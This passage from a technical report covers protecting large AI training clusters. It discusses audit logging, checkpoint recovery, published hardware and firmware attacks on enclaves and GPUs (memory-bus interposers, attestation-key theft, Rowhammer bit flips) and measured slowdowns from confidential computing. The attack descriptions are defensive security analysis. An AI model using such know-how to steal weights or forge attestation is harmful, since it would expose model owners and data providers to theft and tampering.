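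The losses in the last two rows happened because the loggers could not keep up, not because of an attack. An attacker might be able to cause such losses by making the machine very busy just before breaking in. Nitro loses far less, but it normally moves entries from memory to storage only about once a second. Zhao and colleagues accept this delay because Nitro can detect tampering, but an intruder could delete more evidence than with WinSeal.

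None of these tests involved a GPU training cluster. Logging might slow such a cluster less because GPUs do most of their calculations without system calls. But loading data and saving checkpoints require many calls, and a delay on one machine holds up the other 63.

### Enclaves joined to public logs

Audit logs normally record what a program did. A public transparency log can show in advance which programs will have access to sensitive data. Researchers at Google proposed combining such a log with enclaves in *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), and Google later put the idea into practice. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a version for analyzing data, and Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe one that trains language models for Google's Android keyboard:

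1. Google publishes the training program in a public log, along with hashes of the software that will run it and of the service that manages the keys.
2. A phone checks the log, encrypts its user's training data, and attaches a policy that allows only the published program to use the data.
3. The key service, which also runs in enclaves, checks the attestation of the training machines and releases the decryption keys only to approved software.
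4. The program trains the model inside the enclaves and releases only anonymized results.

In the 2024 design, an independent nonprofit runs the log, so Google cannot secretly remove an entry. Anyone can see every program that phones might allow to use their data, but they have to read a program to find out whether it protects privacy as claimed.

The system also prevents Google from misusing old checkpoints. Daly and colleagues give the example of a job that saves an encrypted checkpoint after every round and releases a model every ten rounds. If the job fails during round 206, it can restart from any checkpoint from rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint would let Google release the round 200 model again with different random noise. Comparing the two versions could reveal more about the private data than either alone. The key service prevents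 this by recording which checkpoint belongs to the latest release.

Google used the system to train an English model in three weeks, compared with two months for its predecessor. But the system did not yet use GPUs, and its models had at most 10 million weights. The model in the example has 100 billion, at least 10,000 times as many. Google's staff can also see which encrypted uploads the program uses in each round, but cannot read them.

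The tenant with 64 machines might not want to publish its training program. If a hospital supplied the training data, the tenant could instead use a private log that only the hospital and an independent auditor could read. Google's design also lets a program load some settings and private processing code separately, as long as the published part still guarantees privacy.

Running the log inside enclaves creates another risk, because a single flaw can affect every enclave of the same type. Mishra, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) warn that an attacker who exploits such a flaw could create conflicting versions of the log. Their system, *Pirateship*, first confirms an entry on the assumption that the enclaves work, then checks it in the background on the assumption that some may not. If enclaves fail, only the most recent, unchecked entries are at risk. A tenant could accept the quick confirmation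 for routine entries but wait for the second check before releasing a model's key.

To work, Pirateship needs at least this many machines:

N = 2 × (*c* + *l*) + *s* + 1

Here *c* is the number of machines that may crash, *l* is the number an attacker may control without stopping the log, and *s* is the number an attacker may control without creating conflicting versions. The tenant needs two machines to prevent conflicting versions when one is compromised (*s* = 1), and four if the log must also keep running (*l* = 1). These machines should differ in their cloud provider or type of enclave, so that one flaw does not compromise them all.

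### Responding to an attack and restoring a checkpoint

A log limits damage only if someone reads it in time and has the authority to act. Suppose an attacker starts copying the model's 200 GB of weights through an egress limit of 100 megabits per second. If an engineer sees an alert and blocks the connection within an hour, the attacker gets at most 45 GB. If nobody responds for five hours, the attacker gets all the weights. At 10 gigabits per second, only an automatic response is likely to be fast enough. A later section gives detection times from real intrusions.

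The log also helps the tenant decide which credentials to replace. If the credential service recorded what it issued to the compromised machine, the tenant can revoke those credentials and check where else someone used them. Without that record, the tenant would have to replace every credential the machine might have held, which could stop the whole job.

To recover from a corrupted model, the tenant needs to know when the attack began. Suppose the job saved checkpoints at 8:00, 10:15 and 12:30. At 15:00, the tenant discovers an intrusion and traces it to 11:00. Returning to the 10:15 checkpoint discards 4.75 hours of work on 512 GPUs, or 2,432 GPU-hours. If the logs showed only that the attack began sometime in the past week, the tenant might have to discard a week of work, or about 86,000 GPU-hours. Because 11:00 is only the time of the earliest trace found, the attack may have started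 earlier, and a cautious tenant might choose the 8:00 checkpoint instead.

The tenant also has to keep old checkpoints for longer than an attack is likely to go unnoticed, and record each one's hash outside the cluster when the job saves it. A matching hash later shows that nobody has altered the file since then, but not that the weights were sound when they were saved. To check the weights, the tenant can rerun some of the training from an earlier checkpoint, using the code and data versions in the log, and compare the results for similarity.

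Methods for recovering from hardware failures may not work after an attack. Guo and Tomlinson describe "dynamic replay," in which the remaining machines repeat only the part of a training step that a failed machine lost. This saves time after a crash, but if an attacker has sent false gradients for hours, all the machines have already added them to the model.

Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* reports that a specification from the European standards organization ETSI covers secure logging and how to recover training after a cyberattack. The specification also covers a "Model Bill of Materials," a verifiable record of how a developer trained a model.

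### Continuous logging and the secrets it exposes

Guo and Tomlinson argue that periodic audits do not suit AI data centers. These audits check a system at one point in time, but training systems change constantly as developers update models and move data between storage systems. A two-month training run could begin and end between two annual audits. Guo and Tomlinson recommend automatic, real-time logging wherever a system handles data, with records that trace the data from its arrival to its effect on the model's weights. They acknowledge that such logging is a major engineering challenge if it is not to slow training.

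Periodic audits are still useful for checking the logging system itself. For example, an auditor can read a test checkpoint and see whether the storage servers log the read and whether anyone responds to the alert.

More logging also creates more places for secrets to leak. Commands can contain passwords, web addresses can contain access tokens, and error messages can include pieces of private training data. File names may reveal what a developer is researching. An attacker who can read the logs may find a way into systems that the compromised machine could not reach. On one live cluster, a monitoring system exposed information about other tenants, as a later section describes.

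The tenant can reduce this danger by recording an identifier for each credential instead of the credential itself, and by letting machines add log entries but not read them. Encryption also helps, but the tenant has to choose carefully who holds the key. *EmLog* (2017) describes earlier systems that encrypted logs so that only one particular security chip could decrypt them. This keeps a thief from reading a stolen copy, but investigators may also be unable to read the log if the chip fails.

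Tamper-evident logs make mistakes harder to correct, because removing a password logged by accident breaks the hash chain just as an attacker's change would. It is safer to put only hashes in the permanent log and store the full entries separately, where the tenant can delete them. The software should also add a random value to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, someone could test guesses at a short password by hashing likely versions of the entry and checking for a match.

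## Laboratory attacks on enclaves and accelerators

Key release and attested credentials work only if attackers cannot extract the processor's own secrets. Researchers repeatedly defeated the processor's protections in 2025 and 2026, some by attaching cheap devices to a server's memory and others by using only software on the host. Separate experiments caused errors in GPU memory.

### Spying on the memory bus

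The memory bus carries data between the processor and the memory modules. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP encrypt a confidential virtual machine's data before it reaches the bus. An interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot, therefore captures only encrypted values.

Those values still reveal something because the encryption is deterministic. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the same data at the same address produces the same encrypted value until the key changes. Suppose a program stores either "yes" or "no" at one address, and these always appear on the bus as 7F and 2C. Anyone watching the bus when the program stores a known answer can then read all the later ones without breaking the encryption.

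Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Poster: TEE.fail*, used this weakness to steal an attestation key from an Intel server. When the processor signs a report, it repeatedly looks up numbers in a table, and the secret key determines which ones. The researchers matched encrypted values on the bus to table entries and recovered the key from a single signature. The machine had Intel's fully trusted, up-to-date status at the time.

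The researchers' equipment cost less than $1,000 secondhand, compared with about $170,000 in earlier work, and they assembled the interposer with tweezers and a soldering iron. The interposer could watch only one memory channel, although these servers need at least 16 to run TDX. The researchers therefore also had to control the host's operating system, which they modified to put the data they wanted on that channel. Schneier (2025) reports in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attack takes three minutes.

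Two related attacks from October 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, work on older DDR4 memory. WireTap only observes memory traffic, while Battering RAM redirects memory addresses so that the attacker can reach protected data. Intel and AMD had introduced fixes for an earlier redirection attack, but Battering RAM's device behaves normally while the server starts and begins redirecting addresses only afterward.

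| Attack | Hardware | Equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Third-generation Intel Xeon, DDR4 | Passive interposer made from secondhand parts | Stole an attestation key for SGX, Intel's older enclave for single programs |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 | Active interposer costing under €50 | Gained access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5, DDR5 | Passive interposer setup costing under $1,000 | Stole attestation keys for SGX and TDX, and signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine |

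The cost figures come from Chuang and colleagues and from KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM. SC Media reports that WireTap took 45 minutes to extract its key. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the company's newer server processors, fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, as affected too.

Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update could change how its chips encrypt memory, so buyers of current processors cannot expect a software fix. Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers resisted this type of attack because the encryption varied with every write. Intel dropped that protection on servers as it raised the memory available to an enclave from 512 MB to 1 TB.

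### What an attacker can do with a stolen attestation key

An interposer on one of the tenant's 64 machines exposes data in that machine's ordinary memory. The attacker has to install another interposer to read another machine's memory. A stolen attestation key is far more dangerous because the attacker can use it to sign a false report for any computer, including one with no enclave.

Suppose one of the 64 machines fails and an attacker supplies the replacement. It is an ordinary computer, but its report lists the approved firmware and training software. The tenant's verifier finds a valid signature and an unbroken chain of certificates back to Intel. The key broker then encrypts the checkpoint key so that only the replacement can read it, and the attacker uses the key to decrypt all 200 GB of weights. The replacement also receives a credential to join the job, so it can send false gradients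 to the other 63 machines.

GPU attestation does not prevent this. In the design that Gu and colleagues describe, software in the confidential virtual machine checks the GPU's report. An attacker who has faked the virtual machine also controls that software.

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the problem using dstack, a toolkit for running containers in TDX. They forged the CPU's evidence and presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own, so they did not have to break the GPU or steal its key. They then ran a programming notebook and a chatbot interface with no enclave protection, and both passed NVIDIA's attestation.

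A tenant can reduce the danger by listing the 64 processors it has rented, plus any spares, and refusing evidence from all others. An attacker would then need a key from one of the listed processors rather than from any vulnerable processor. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting such lists, or checks that the hardware is in a known cloud. The provider has to identify its processors truthfully, and the tenant has to update the list whenever a technician replaces a processor.

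### Flaws that a malicious host can exploit

An attacker who controls the host may not need an interposer. The best-documented recent attacks of this kind target AMD's SEV-SNP, which relies on a table that records who owns each page of memory. AMD's security processor, a small separate processor on the chip, sets up the table when the host turns on SEV-SNP.

*RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) describes a brief gap in the table's protection during setup. A single eight-byte write during that gap let the host corrupt the whole table. The attack succeeded every time, and it let the host read and alter a confidential virtual machine's memory, turn on its debugging mode and forge its attestation.

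Two later attacks reached similar results through the connections between parts of the processor. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) used malicious startup firmware to misdirect the security processor's writes, so that it continued as if it had set up the table when it had not. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) made the security processor change settings that the host could not change itself, which turned off the protection that stops devices from reading a confidential virtual machine's memory. The *BREAKFAST* attacks took 1 to 25 milliseconds.

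Many processors run two programs at once on each core, a feature called simultaneous multithreading (SMT). In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) found that a host using one half of a core could make a program on the other half look for data in the wrong place. They used the flaw to recover a private encryption key, log in without the right password and gain administrator rights inside a confidential virtual machine.

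| Attack | Processors | What the attacker must control | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse | AMD Zen 3, 4 and 5 | Hypervisor | AMD has released updates |
| StackWarp | Flaw confirmed on eight AMD chips, from Zen to Zen 5 | Hypervisor, with SMT on | AMD has released updates; turning off SMT also works |
| FABRICKED | AMD EPYC server processors | Hypervisor and startup firmware | AMD has released or scheduled firmware updates |
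| BREAKFAST | AMD Zen 4 and 5 | Hypervisor | Firmware update, at least for one of its two flaws |
| BadFuse | AMD EPYC 7413 (Zen 3) | Host, including its firmware | AMD considered no action necessary |

Only two of the eight chips in the StackWarp tests support AMD's encrypted virtual machines. The other six include the Zen 5 chip, which was a desktop processor.

The updates protect a tenant only if the provider installs them and the tenant's verifier rejects older versions. Thomas-Krenn's *AMD Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), a server maker's guide, lists a December 2025 firmware update for one of the BREAKFAST flaws on Zen 3 servers, along with the minimum version an attestation should show. New flaws continue to appear. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* (June 2026) describes another way for a malicious hypervisor to corrupt data in a confidential virtual machine on fourth- and fifth-generation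 EPYC processors.

AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* gives the FABRICKED flaw a severity score of 5.9 out of 10. The score accounts for the attacker needing administrator rights on the host. This is reasonable for most software, but a tenant who buys an enclave for protection from the host should assume the attacker already has those rights.

The focus on AMD does not show that Intel's enclaves are safer. Schlüter and colleagues also wanted to study Intel's equivalent, but found this infeasible because Intel's checks are proprietary and undocumented. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes a flaw that might let a confidential virtual machine read the memory of Intel's trusted module one bit at a time. Another tenant could attempt this attack on a shared server, but not on a server rented entirely by one customer.

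### When updating the firmware is not enough

Tenants can make most firmware flaws less dangerous by requiring updated firmware, but BadFuse defeats this precaution on the AMD processor its discoverers tested.

AMD gives each firmware version its own signing key, derived from a secret seed inside the chip. In simplified form, the chip calculates the secret for version *v* by hashing the seed repeatedly:

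number of hashes = 255 − *v*

Firmware version 10 receives a secret produced by 245 hashes, and version 8 receives one produced by 247. Version 10 can compute version 8's secret by hashing its own twice more, but version 8 cannot compute version 10's because reversing a hash is impractical. A flaw in old firmware should therefore never let an attacker impersonate new firmware.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the seed itself using only software. They used a known flaw in old firmware to run their own code on the security processor, then exploited missing write protection on the part of the chip that stores the seed. An attacker with the seed can calculate the key for every firmware version and forge reports from any of them.

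AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depends on an older flaw. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* says firmware from 2021 onward prevents attackers from exploiting that flaw. But a malicious host can reinstall the older firmware, steal the seed and then claim to be running the newest version. AMD's reply does not address this, although each firmware version has a separate key in order to prevent it.

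The safest response is to reject attestations from this generation of processors. A tenant whose 64 machines all have newer processors should still check that its verifier does this, because a verifier that accepts any genuine AMD chip might accept a forged report from an old one.

The attacker might be a customer rather than an employee of the provider. A customer who rents a bare-metal server may have enough control to install old firmware if the provider has not blocked it, and could then take the seed and use it after the server has passed to someone else.

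### Bit errors in GPU memory

Memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge in a cell. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some cells so often that bits in nearby cells flip. The program does not need to write to the cells it changes, so ordinary memory permissions do not stop it.

Flipping a single bit can greatly change a model weight. In a common 16-bit format, five of the bits set the number's scale. For a weight of 0.5, those bits are 01110, and flipping the first one to 1 turns the weight into 32,768.

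Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to cause such errors in GPU memory. They ran an ordinary program, without administrator rights, on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. The attacker and the victim took turns using the same GPU. *GPUHammer* reports up to eight changed bits and drops of up to 80% in the accuracy of the victim's model. NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error correction, which stores extra bits so that the hardware can detect and repair errors.

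Earlier attacks damaged models, but in 2026 researchers showed that an attack could take over the machine. *GPUBreach* describes an attack on the GPU's page tables, which determine what memory each program can reach. Changing them gave the attacker access to other tenants' GPU memory. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack also leaked secret keys from an NVIDIA cryptography library and gave the attacker administrator access to the host. It succeeded even when the IOMMU, a hardware feature that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can access, was on.

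Two other teams attacked page tables at about the same time. One attack, GeForge, changed 1,171 bits on an RTX 3060 and 202 on an RTX A6000. According to Tom's Hardware, the researchers tested 25 GPUs with GDDR6 memory and found most vulnerable, but could not compromise cards with the newer GDDR6X or GDDR7.

In August 2026, an attack called GPUThor bypassed the error correction that NVIDIA had recommended against Rowhammer. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that it let an ordinary program gain administrator access to the host on four workstation cards: the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. Root (2026), in *GPUThor*, a post from the security company Kaspersky, more cautiously calls the attack only "partially effective." Error correction is still worth using because it can repair many accidental errors, but tenants can no longer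 rely on it as a complete defense against Rowhammer.

These results do not transfer directly to a large training cluster. GPUs such as the H100 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), while the successful attacks were all on GDDR6. A tenant who rents whole servers also doesn't share GPUs with other tenants.

If similar attacks worked on HBM, the main danger to the example job would come from code already inside it. A malicious package with limited rights could gain administrator access to the machine and use any credentials stored there. GPU confidential mode would probably not prevent the bit errors, because its firewall blocks unauthorized requests, not electrical interference between memory cells.

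### The Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstration

An attacker may also want to change a model's behavior without making it obviously worse. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), published by the security company Eclypsium on October 29, 2026, describes a demonstration the company carried out with NVIDIA. According to Garland, the demonstration showed that an attacker who compromises the systems beneath a model could influence the model, including its reasoning, without traditional security tools detecting it.

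This is plausible because most security software runs on the operating system and can inspect little of the firmware beneath it. Controls against theft would not help either, because an attacker can alter a model without sending data out of the cluster.

Eclypsium sells products that protect firmware and hardware, including AI infrastructure, so it benefits if customers conclude that their existing tools miss such attacks. NVIDIA's participation makes the demonstration more credible but does not show how easily an outsider could gain the same access to a well-run cluster.

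### The dispute over physical attacks

AMD and Intel do not dispute that the memory-bus attacks work. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's scope. Intel (2025) notes that WireTap and Battering RAM assume an attacker with direct access to the hardware. Both companies' threat models rely on the data center to keep such attackers out.

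Chuang and colleagues argue that this overlooks that many customers use enclaves so they don't have to trust the data center's operator. The operator's own guards and locked doors offer no protection if the operator is the attacker.

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, similarly criticizes cloud providers in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) for often presenting enclaves as equivalent to running the work on the customer's premises, although chipmakers exclude physical attacks from the threats their enclaves are meant to stop. ANSSI still recommends enclaves as an extra layer of defense, but considers them inadequate against a hostile administrator who makes targeted, active attacks. It advises customers worried about such attacks to use dedicated hardware or a provider they trust.

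Vendors set the limits of a threat model partly for business reasons. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes fixes for a different physical attack that AMD also considered out of scope. Those fixes required only firmware updates, whereas stopping the memory-bus attacks would require new hardware and probably reduce performance.

How much this matters to the tenant with 64 machines depends on the attacker's position. The chipmakers' exclusion of physical attacks matters little if the attacker is a neighboring tenant, who normally can't touch the server, or malicious code inside the job, which can already read the data that the enclave protects.

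The chipmakers' threat model covers an attacker who controls the host through software, and the tenant can reasonably expect chipmakers to fix flaws such as RMPocalypse. But the model excludes physical attacks, which weakens protection against this attacker too. The attacker could buy a server, steal its attestation key in private and use the key to deceive a tenant in a distant data center. Guards at that data center would not prevent this, and the tenant would need to have listed its own processors in advance to detect it.

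The tenant depends on the provider for protection against anyone with physical access. That may be acceptable if the tenant trusts the provider but worries about an individual administrator, because someone who manages servers remotely may not be allowed into the building. It is not acceptable if the tenant fears the provider, or a government that can compel the provider to cooperate.

The experiments show that these attacks are possible on particular hardware, but not that they are common or would be easy in a guarded data center. The researchers could open their machines and change the software freely. An intruder would have to get past the guards, shut down the right server and install the interposer unnoticed. Doing this on all 64 machines would be much harder, although the equipment would cost less than $64,000 at Chuang and colleagues' prices.

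Shutting down the server would interrupt a training job, but the tenant might not recognize this as an attack, because machines in large clusters fail often and technicians regularly open them. The tenant can ask the provider to match every outage with a repair record and treat any outage without one as a possible intrusion. This would not catch an interposer installed before the server was delivered, a route The Hacker News (2025) notes in its account of WireTap.

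## Measured effects of enclaves on training speed

In two 2026 studies of single machines with eight GPUs, training steps took 11% to 48% longer inside an enclave than outside one. Neither study measured training across several machines, where the slowdown could be much larger because GPU confidential mode has blocked the fastest route between a GPU and the network.

### Confidential AI's paired runs

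The most carefully controlled figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, which Confidential AI published in June 2026. The company ran each training job twice on one server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, once in an Intel TDX confidential virtual machine with GPU confidential mode on and once in an ordinary virtual machine with it off. Both runs used the same disks and GPUs, so the protection should account for nearly all of the difference in speed.

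An early, uncontrolled test suggested that enclaves slowed a job by 16%, when the real figure was 2%, because earlier programs had left a GPU in an abnormal state. Confidential AI therefore restarted the system before each measured run.

Two of the training tests used a "dense" model with 41 billion weights, all of which are used to process every piece of text. One of these tests used bf16, a 16-bit number format, and the other used FP8, an 8-bit format meant to speed up arithmetic. The remaining test used a mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion weights, which sends each piece of text through only some of its parts.

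| Model | Step without protection | Step with protection | Increase in step time | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, bf16 | 13.95 seconds | 15.8 seconds | 13.3% | 11.7% |
| Dense, FP8 | 14.5 seconds | 18.0 seconds | 24.1% | 19.4% |
| Mixture of experts | 2.16 seconds | 2.40 seconds | 11.1% | 10.0% |

The last two columns show the same slowdown in different ways. In an hour, the dense bf16 job completes 258 steps without protection and 228 with it, which is 11.7% fewer. The step time rises by a larger percentage, 13.3%, because the extra 1.85 seconds are divided by the original 13.95 seconds rather than the new 15.8. At this rate, a 60-day training run takes 68 days.

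Confidential AI summarizes the training slowdown as 10% to 13%, a range that leaves out the FP8 result. It recommends bf16 and attributes the FP8 slowdown to communication taking up a larger share of a shorter step. But the FP8 steps in this test were longer than the bf16 steps even without protection, so the explanation does not fit the measurements.

Confidential AI sells confidential computing, so it benefits if the slowdown looks small. Both models tested were its own, and the paper gives only one pair of step times for each test, with no range. In the paper's inference tests, individual runs varied by about two percentage points, so the difference between 11% and 13% may only reflect variation between runs.

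Both runs used virtual machines, so the comparison also excludes the slowdown from virtualization. A tenant who moves from bare metal to a confidential virtual machine might lose somewhat more speed than the table shows.

### Where the extra time goes

Arithmetic inside the GPU runs at almost full speed, so the extra time comes from sending commands and data into and out of it.

The CPU controls the GPU by sending it commands, such as an instruction to multiply two matrices. In confidential mode, these commands travel over an encrypted channel. Confidential AI found that issuing one command to a single GPU took 15.7 microseconds in this mode, compared with 3.45 outside it. With eight GPUs in the enclave, a command took about 31 microseconds.

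If a training step contained 10,000 commands and the GPU had to wait for each one, an extra 12 microseconds per command would add 0.12 seconds. The delay is often smaller because the CPU can send commands while the GPU is still working on a long calculation. Software can also record a series of commands as a "CUDA graph," which the CPU then starts with a single command. In a synthetic test that imitated text generation, with about 181 commands per step, protection made each step 2.41 times as long without a graph and 1.04 times as long with one.

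Collective operations are the other main cause of slowdown. Confidential AI split each layer of the dense model across all eight GPUs. The GPUs then had to combine their partial results many times per step with an all-reduce, a collective operation that adds up their values and gives every GPU the total. The mixture-of-experts model relied on an all-to-all, in which each GPU sends different data to every other GPU.

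In a separate test on four GPUs, encryption slowed an all-reduce from 185 to 156 GB per second and an all-to-all from 149 to 130 GB per second. The paper lists both drops as 10%, but they work out to 15.7% and 12.8%. At the lower speed, the same all-reduce takes 18.6% longer.

Confidential AI attributes the entire training slowdown to encrypted collective operations, but the bandwidth figures alone do not support this. The lower bandwidth would make a step made up entirely of all-reduce operations 18.6% longer, yet the FP8 step became 24.1% longer. Lower bandwidth could explain the 13.3% increase with bf16 only if all-reduce operations took up 71% of the unprotected step, with no calculation at the same time.

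Slower commands may account for some of the rest. Short messages between GPUs also slow down more than long ones, with the delay for a small write rising from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. Confidential mode on Blackwell GPUs disables multicast, which lets the NVLink switches do part of the work of a collective operation. Losing it may have hurt performance in the eight-GPU training jobs more than in the four-GPU bandwidth test.

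### Larger losses in fine-tuning

A second set of measurements, also from June 2026, showed larger slowdowns. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) reports tests of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, on two servers. One had eight H200 GPUs, from the older Hopper generation, and the other had eight B300 GPUs, from the Blackwell generation.

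They compared full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, with LoRA, a cheaper method that trains only a small set of added weights.

| Model and GPUs | Method | Loss of throughput | Increase in step time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, eight H200s | Full fine-tuning | 18.0% | 22.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B, eight H200s | LoRA | 32.3% | 47.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, eight B300s | Full fine-tuning | 21.0% | 26.6% |
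| Llama 3.3 70B, eight B300s | LoRA | 29.7% | 42.2% |

LoRA slows down more than full fine-tuning because each step requires less calculation but many of the same commands and transfers, so the fixed overhead takes up a larger share of the step's time. The example job with 64 machines updates all the model's weights, so the full fine-tuning results are a better guide to its slowdown.

Verma and Drean ran each job once per mode and typically took the median speed over 80 to 100 steps, so their results are less precise than the decimals in the table suggest. Their company, Tinfoil, runs AI models inside enclaves. Like Confidential AI, it has a commercial reason to prefer low slowdown figures, which makes these high ones more credible.

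Training slowed considerably even on H200s, which are Hopper GPUs and leave NVLink traffic unencrypted. Verma and Drean found that confidential mode added 9 to 13 microseconds to each small exchange between H200s and 10 to 15 between B300s. They concluded that most of this delay comes from the GPU's firmware preparing the exchange, not from encrypting the data. Large transfers kept 94% of their normal speed on the H200s and 89% on the B300s.

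The two studies used different models, GPUs and training software, so the reason for the gap between their results is uncertain. The amount of calculation per step may explain part of it. Confidential AI's dense model took about 14 seconds per step, long enough that fixed delays would add little to the total. Verma and Drean do not give their step times.

A standard optimization can also slow data transfers in an enclave. Programmers usually speed up transfers between the CPU and GPU with "pinned" memory, which the operating system keeps in a fixed place so that the GPU can read it directly. On the B300 server, confidential mode cut the speed of pinned transfers from 55.7 GB per second to between 4 and 11. Transfers from ordinary memory fell only from 19.2 to 15.0 GB per second, which made them faster than pinned transfers.

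These transfers add little time when a job saves checkpoints. At 10 GB per second for each GPU, copying a checkpoint the size of Lablup's off the GPUs takes about a quarter of a second, and this happens only once every few hours.

### Why an early study found a 41-fold slowdown

In early 2025, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang et al.) reported far worse results. With four GPUs, training steps took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019.

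They studied data-parallel training, in which every GPU keeps a full copy of the model and the GPUs combine their gradients with a "ring" all-reduce. Each GPU divides its gradients into as many pieces as there are GPUs, then passes one piece at a time to its neighbor. With *n* GPUs, it takes *n* − 1 rounds to add up the pieces and another *n* − 1 to distribute the totals. In every round, each GPU encrypts the piece it sends and decrypts the piece it receives. If a training step contains *k* of these all-reduce operations, the number of encryptions and decryptions per GPU is:

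4 × *k* × (*n* − 1)

Training GPT-2 XL on four GPUs required 142 all-reduce operations per step, so each GPU had to perform 1,704 encryptions and decryptions. ResNet-50, a much smaller image-recognition model, required only five all-reduce operations, and therefore 60 encryptions and decryptions per GPU.

The results differ from later ones mainly because the researchers had to imitate the hardware. NVIDIA had not yet released drivers for using several GPUs in one enclave, so the researchers wrote their own encryption programs and ran them on the GPUs. They checked these programs against a real enclave with one H100, and the running times for language models differed by only 1.3% on average. But because the check used a single GPU, it did not cover the traffic between GPUs that caused the slowdown.

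NVIDIA's own designs avoid most of this work, because Blackwell GPUs have built-in NVLink encryption and Hopper's Protected PCIe mode leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted. NVIDIA has since made Protected PCIe generally available for servers with eight GPUs. Lee, Wang and colleagues considered the mode too weak because they assumed an attacker could tap the NVLink connections.

Sending gradients in many small batches made the slowdown worse. PyTorch uses these batches, called buckets, so that it can start sending some gradients while the GPU is still calculating others. This normally saves time, but with the imitation enclave, each extra bucket added another round of slow encryption. GPT-2 XL was also trained with only one example per GPU at a time, so little calculation could overlap with the delay.

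Enlarging the buckets cut the number of transfers per step from 145 to nine. Each transfer took 1.6 times as long to protect, but the total time spent on protection fell by 90%, and the slowdown on four GPUs fell from 41.6 times to about three times. Sharded training, the method in the example job, took 21% longer in a test with two GPUs.

The 41-fold figure is therefore a poor guide to current eight-GPU machines, but it is still a useful warning for a tenant who encrypts traffic between machines in software. By the same formula, each machine in a ring of 64 would perform 252 encryptions and decryptions per all-reduce, compared with 12 in a ring of four. The amount of data each machine sends grows much less, from 1.5 times the size of its gradients in a ring of four to just under twice in a ring of 64, because the pieces get smaller. The added time comes mostly from the fixed work for each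 message, so sending fewer, larger messages should help.

### Why inference figures do not carry over

Most published measurements cover inference, and many show small slowdowns. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports throughput losses of 1.0% to 7.5% on B300 GPUs, and Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found losses of 4% to 8% on a single H100. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found larger losses. Their token counts show drops of 15.0% and 17.5% for two models, but they report 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference by the protected speed instead of the unprotected speed.

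A single H100 running a trained model exchanges little with the CPU beyond prompts and answers, and it doesn't have to combine gradients with other GPUs or wait for them. Chrapek and colleagues note that data transfers are minimal in inference but large in training.

Confidential AI's tests on the same server show that the slowdown in inference can understate or overstate the slowdown in training. A large mixture-of-experts model on eight GPUs with well-configured software lost only about 3% of its inference throughput, far less than the training jobs lost. But a smaller model on one GPU with standard software lost 34% to 39%, more than any of the training jobs. Generating text requires the CPU to read back each new word or word fragment, and the enclave made the GPU wait for this, a delay that training doesn't have.

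### Training across several machines

The example job uses 64 machines, but neither 2026 study measured traffic between machines. Ordinary clusters use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets network cards read and write GPU memory directly. On Confidential AI's system, GPU confidential mode blocked GPUDirect RDMA because the GPU does not let an outside device read its protected memory.

The data has to take a detour instead:

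1. The sending GPU encrypts the data and copies it to the CPU's side of the machine.
2. Software in the confidential virtual machine decrypts it, then encrypts it again for the network if the tenant wants protection there.
3. The network card sends it to the other machine.
4. Software on that machine decrypts it, encrypts it for the receiving GPU and passes it on.

Each of the eight network ports on a machine in Lablup's cluster can carry 50 GB per second. Confidential AI measured about 10 GB per second on the encrypted path between the CPU and one GPU, and using more CPU threads did not make it faster. As a rough estimate, if each GPU sends 10 GB per step, the transfer would take 0.2 seconds directly through a network port and 1 second through the encrypted CPU path.

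The example job would send considerably more. Each machine exchanges 175 GB with the rest of its group during the forward pass, a similar amount when it reassembles the weights for the backward pass, and a similar amount of gradients. The total is about 525 GB per machine, or 66 GB per GPU, excluding a smaller exchange between the eight groups.

| Data per GPU per step | Direct route, 50 GB per second | Detour, 10 GB per second | Detour, 3 GB per second |
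|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GB | 0.2 seconds | 1 second | 3.3 seconds |
| 66 GB (example job) | 1.3 seconds | 6.6 seconds | 22 seconds |

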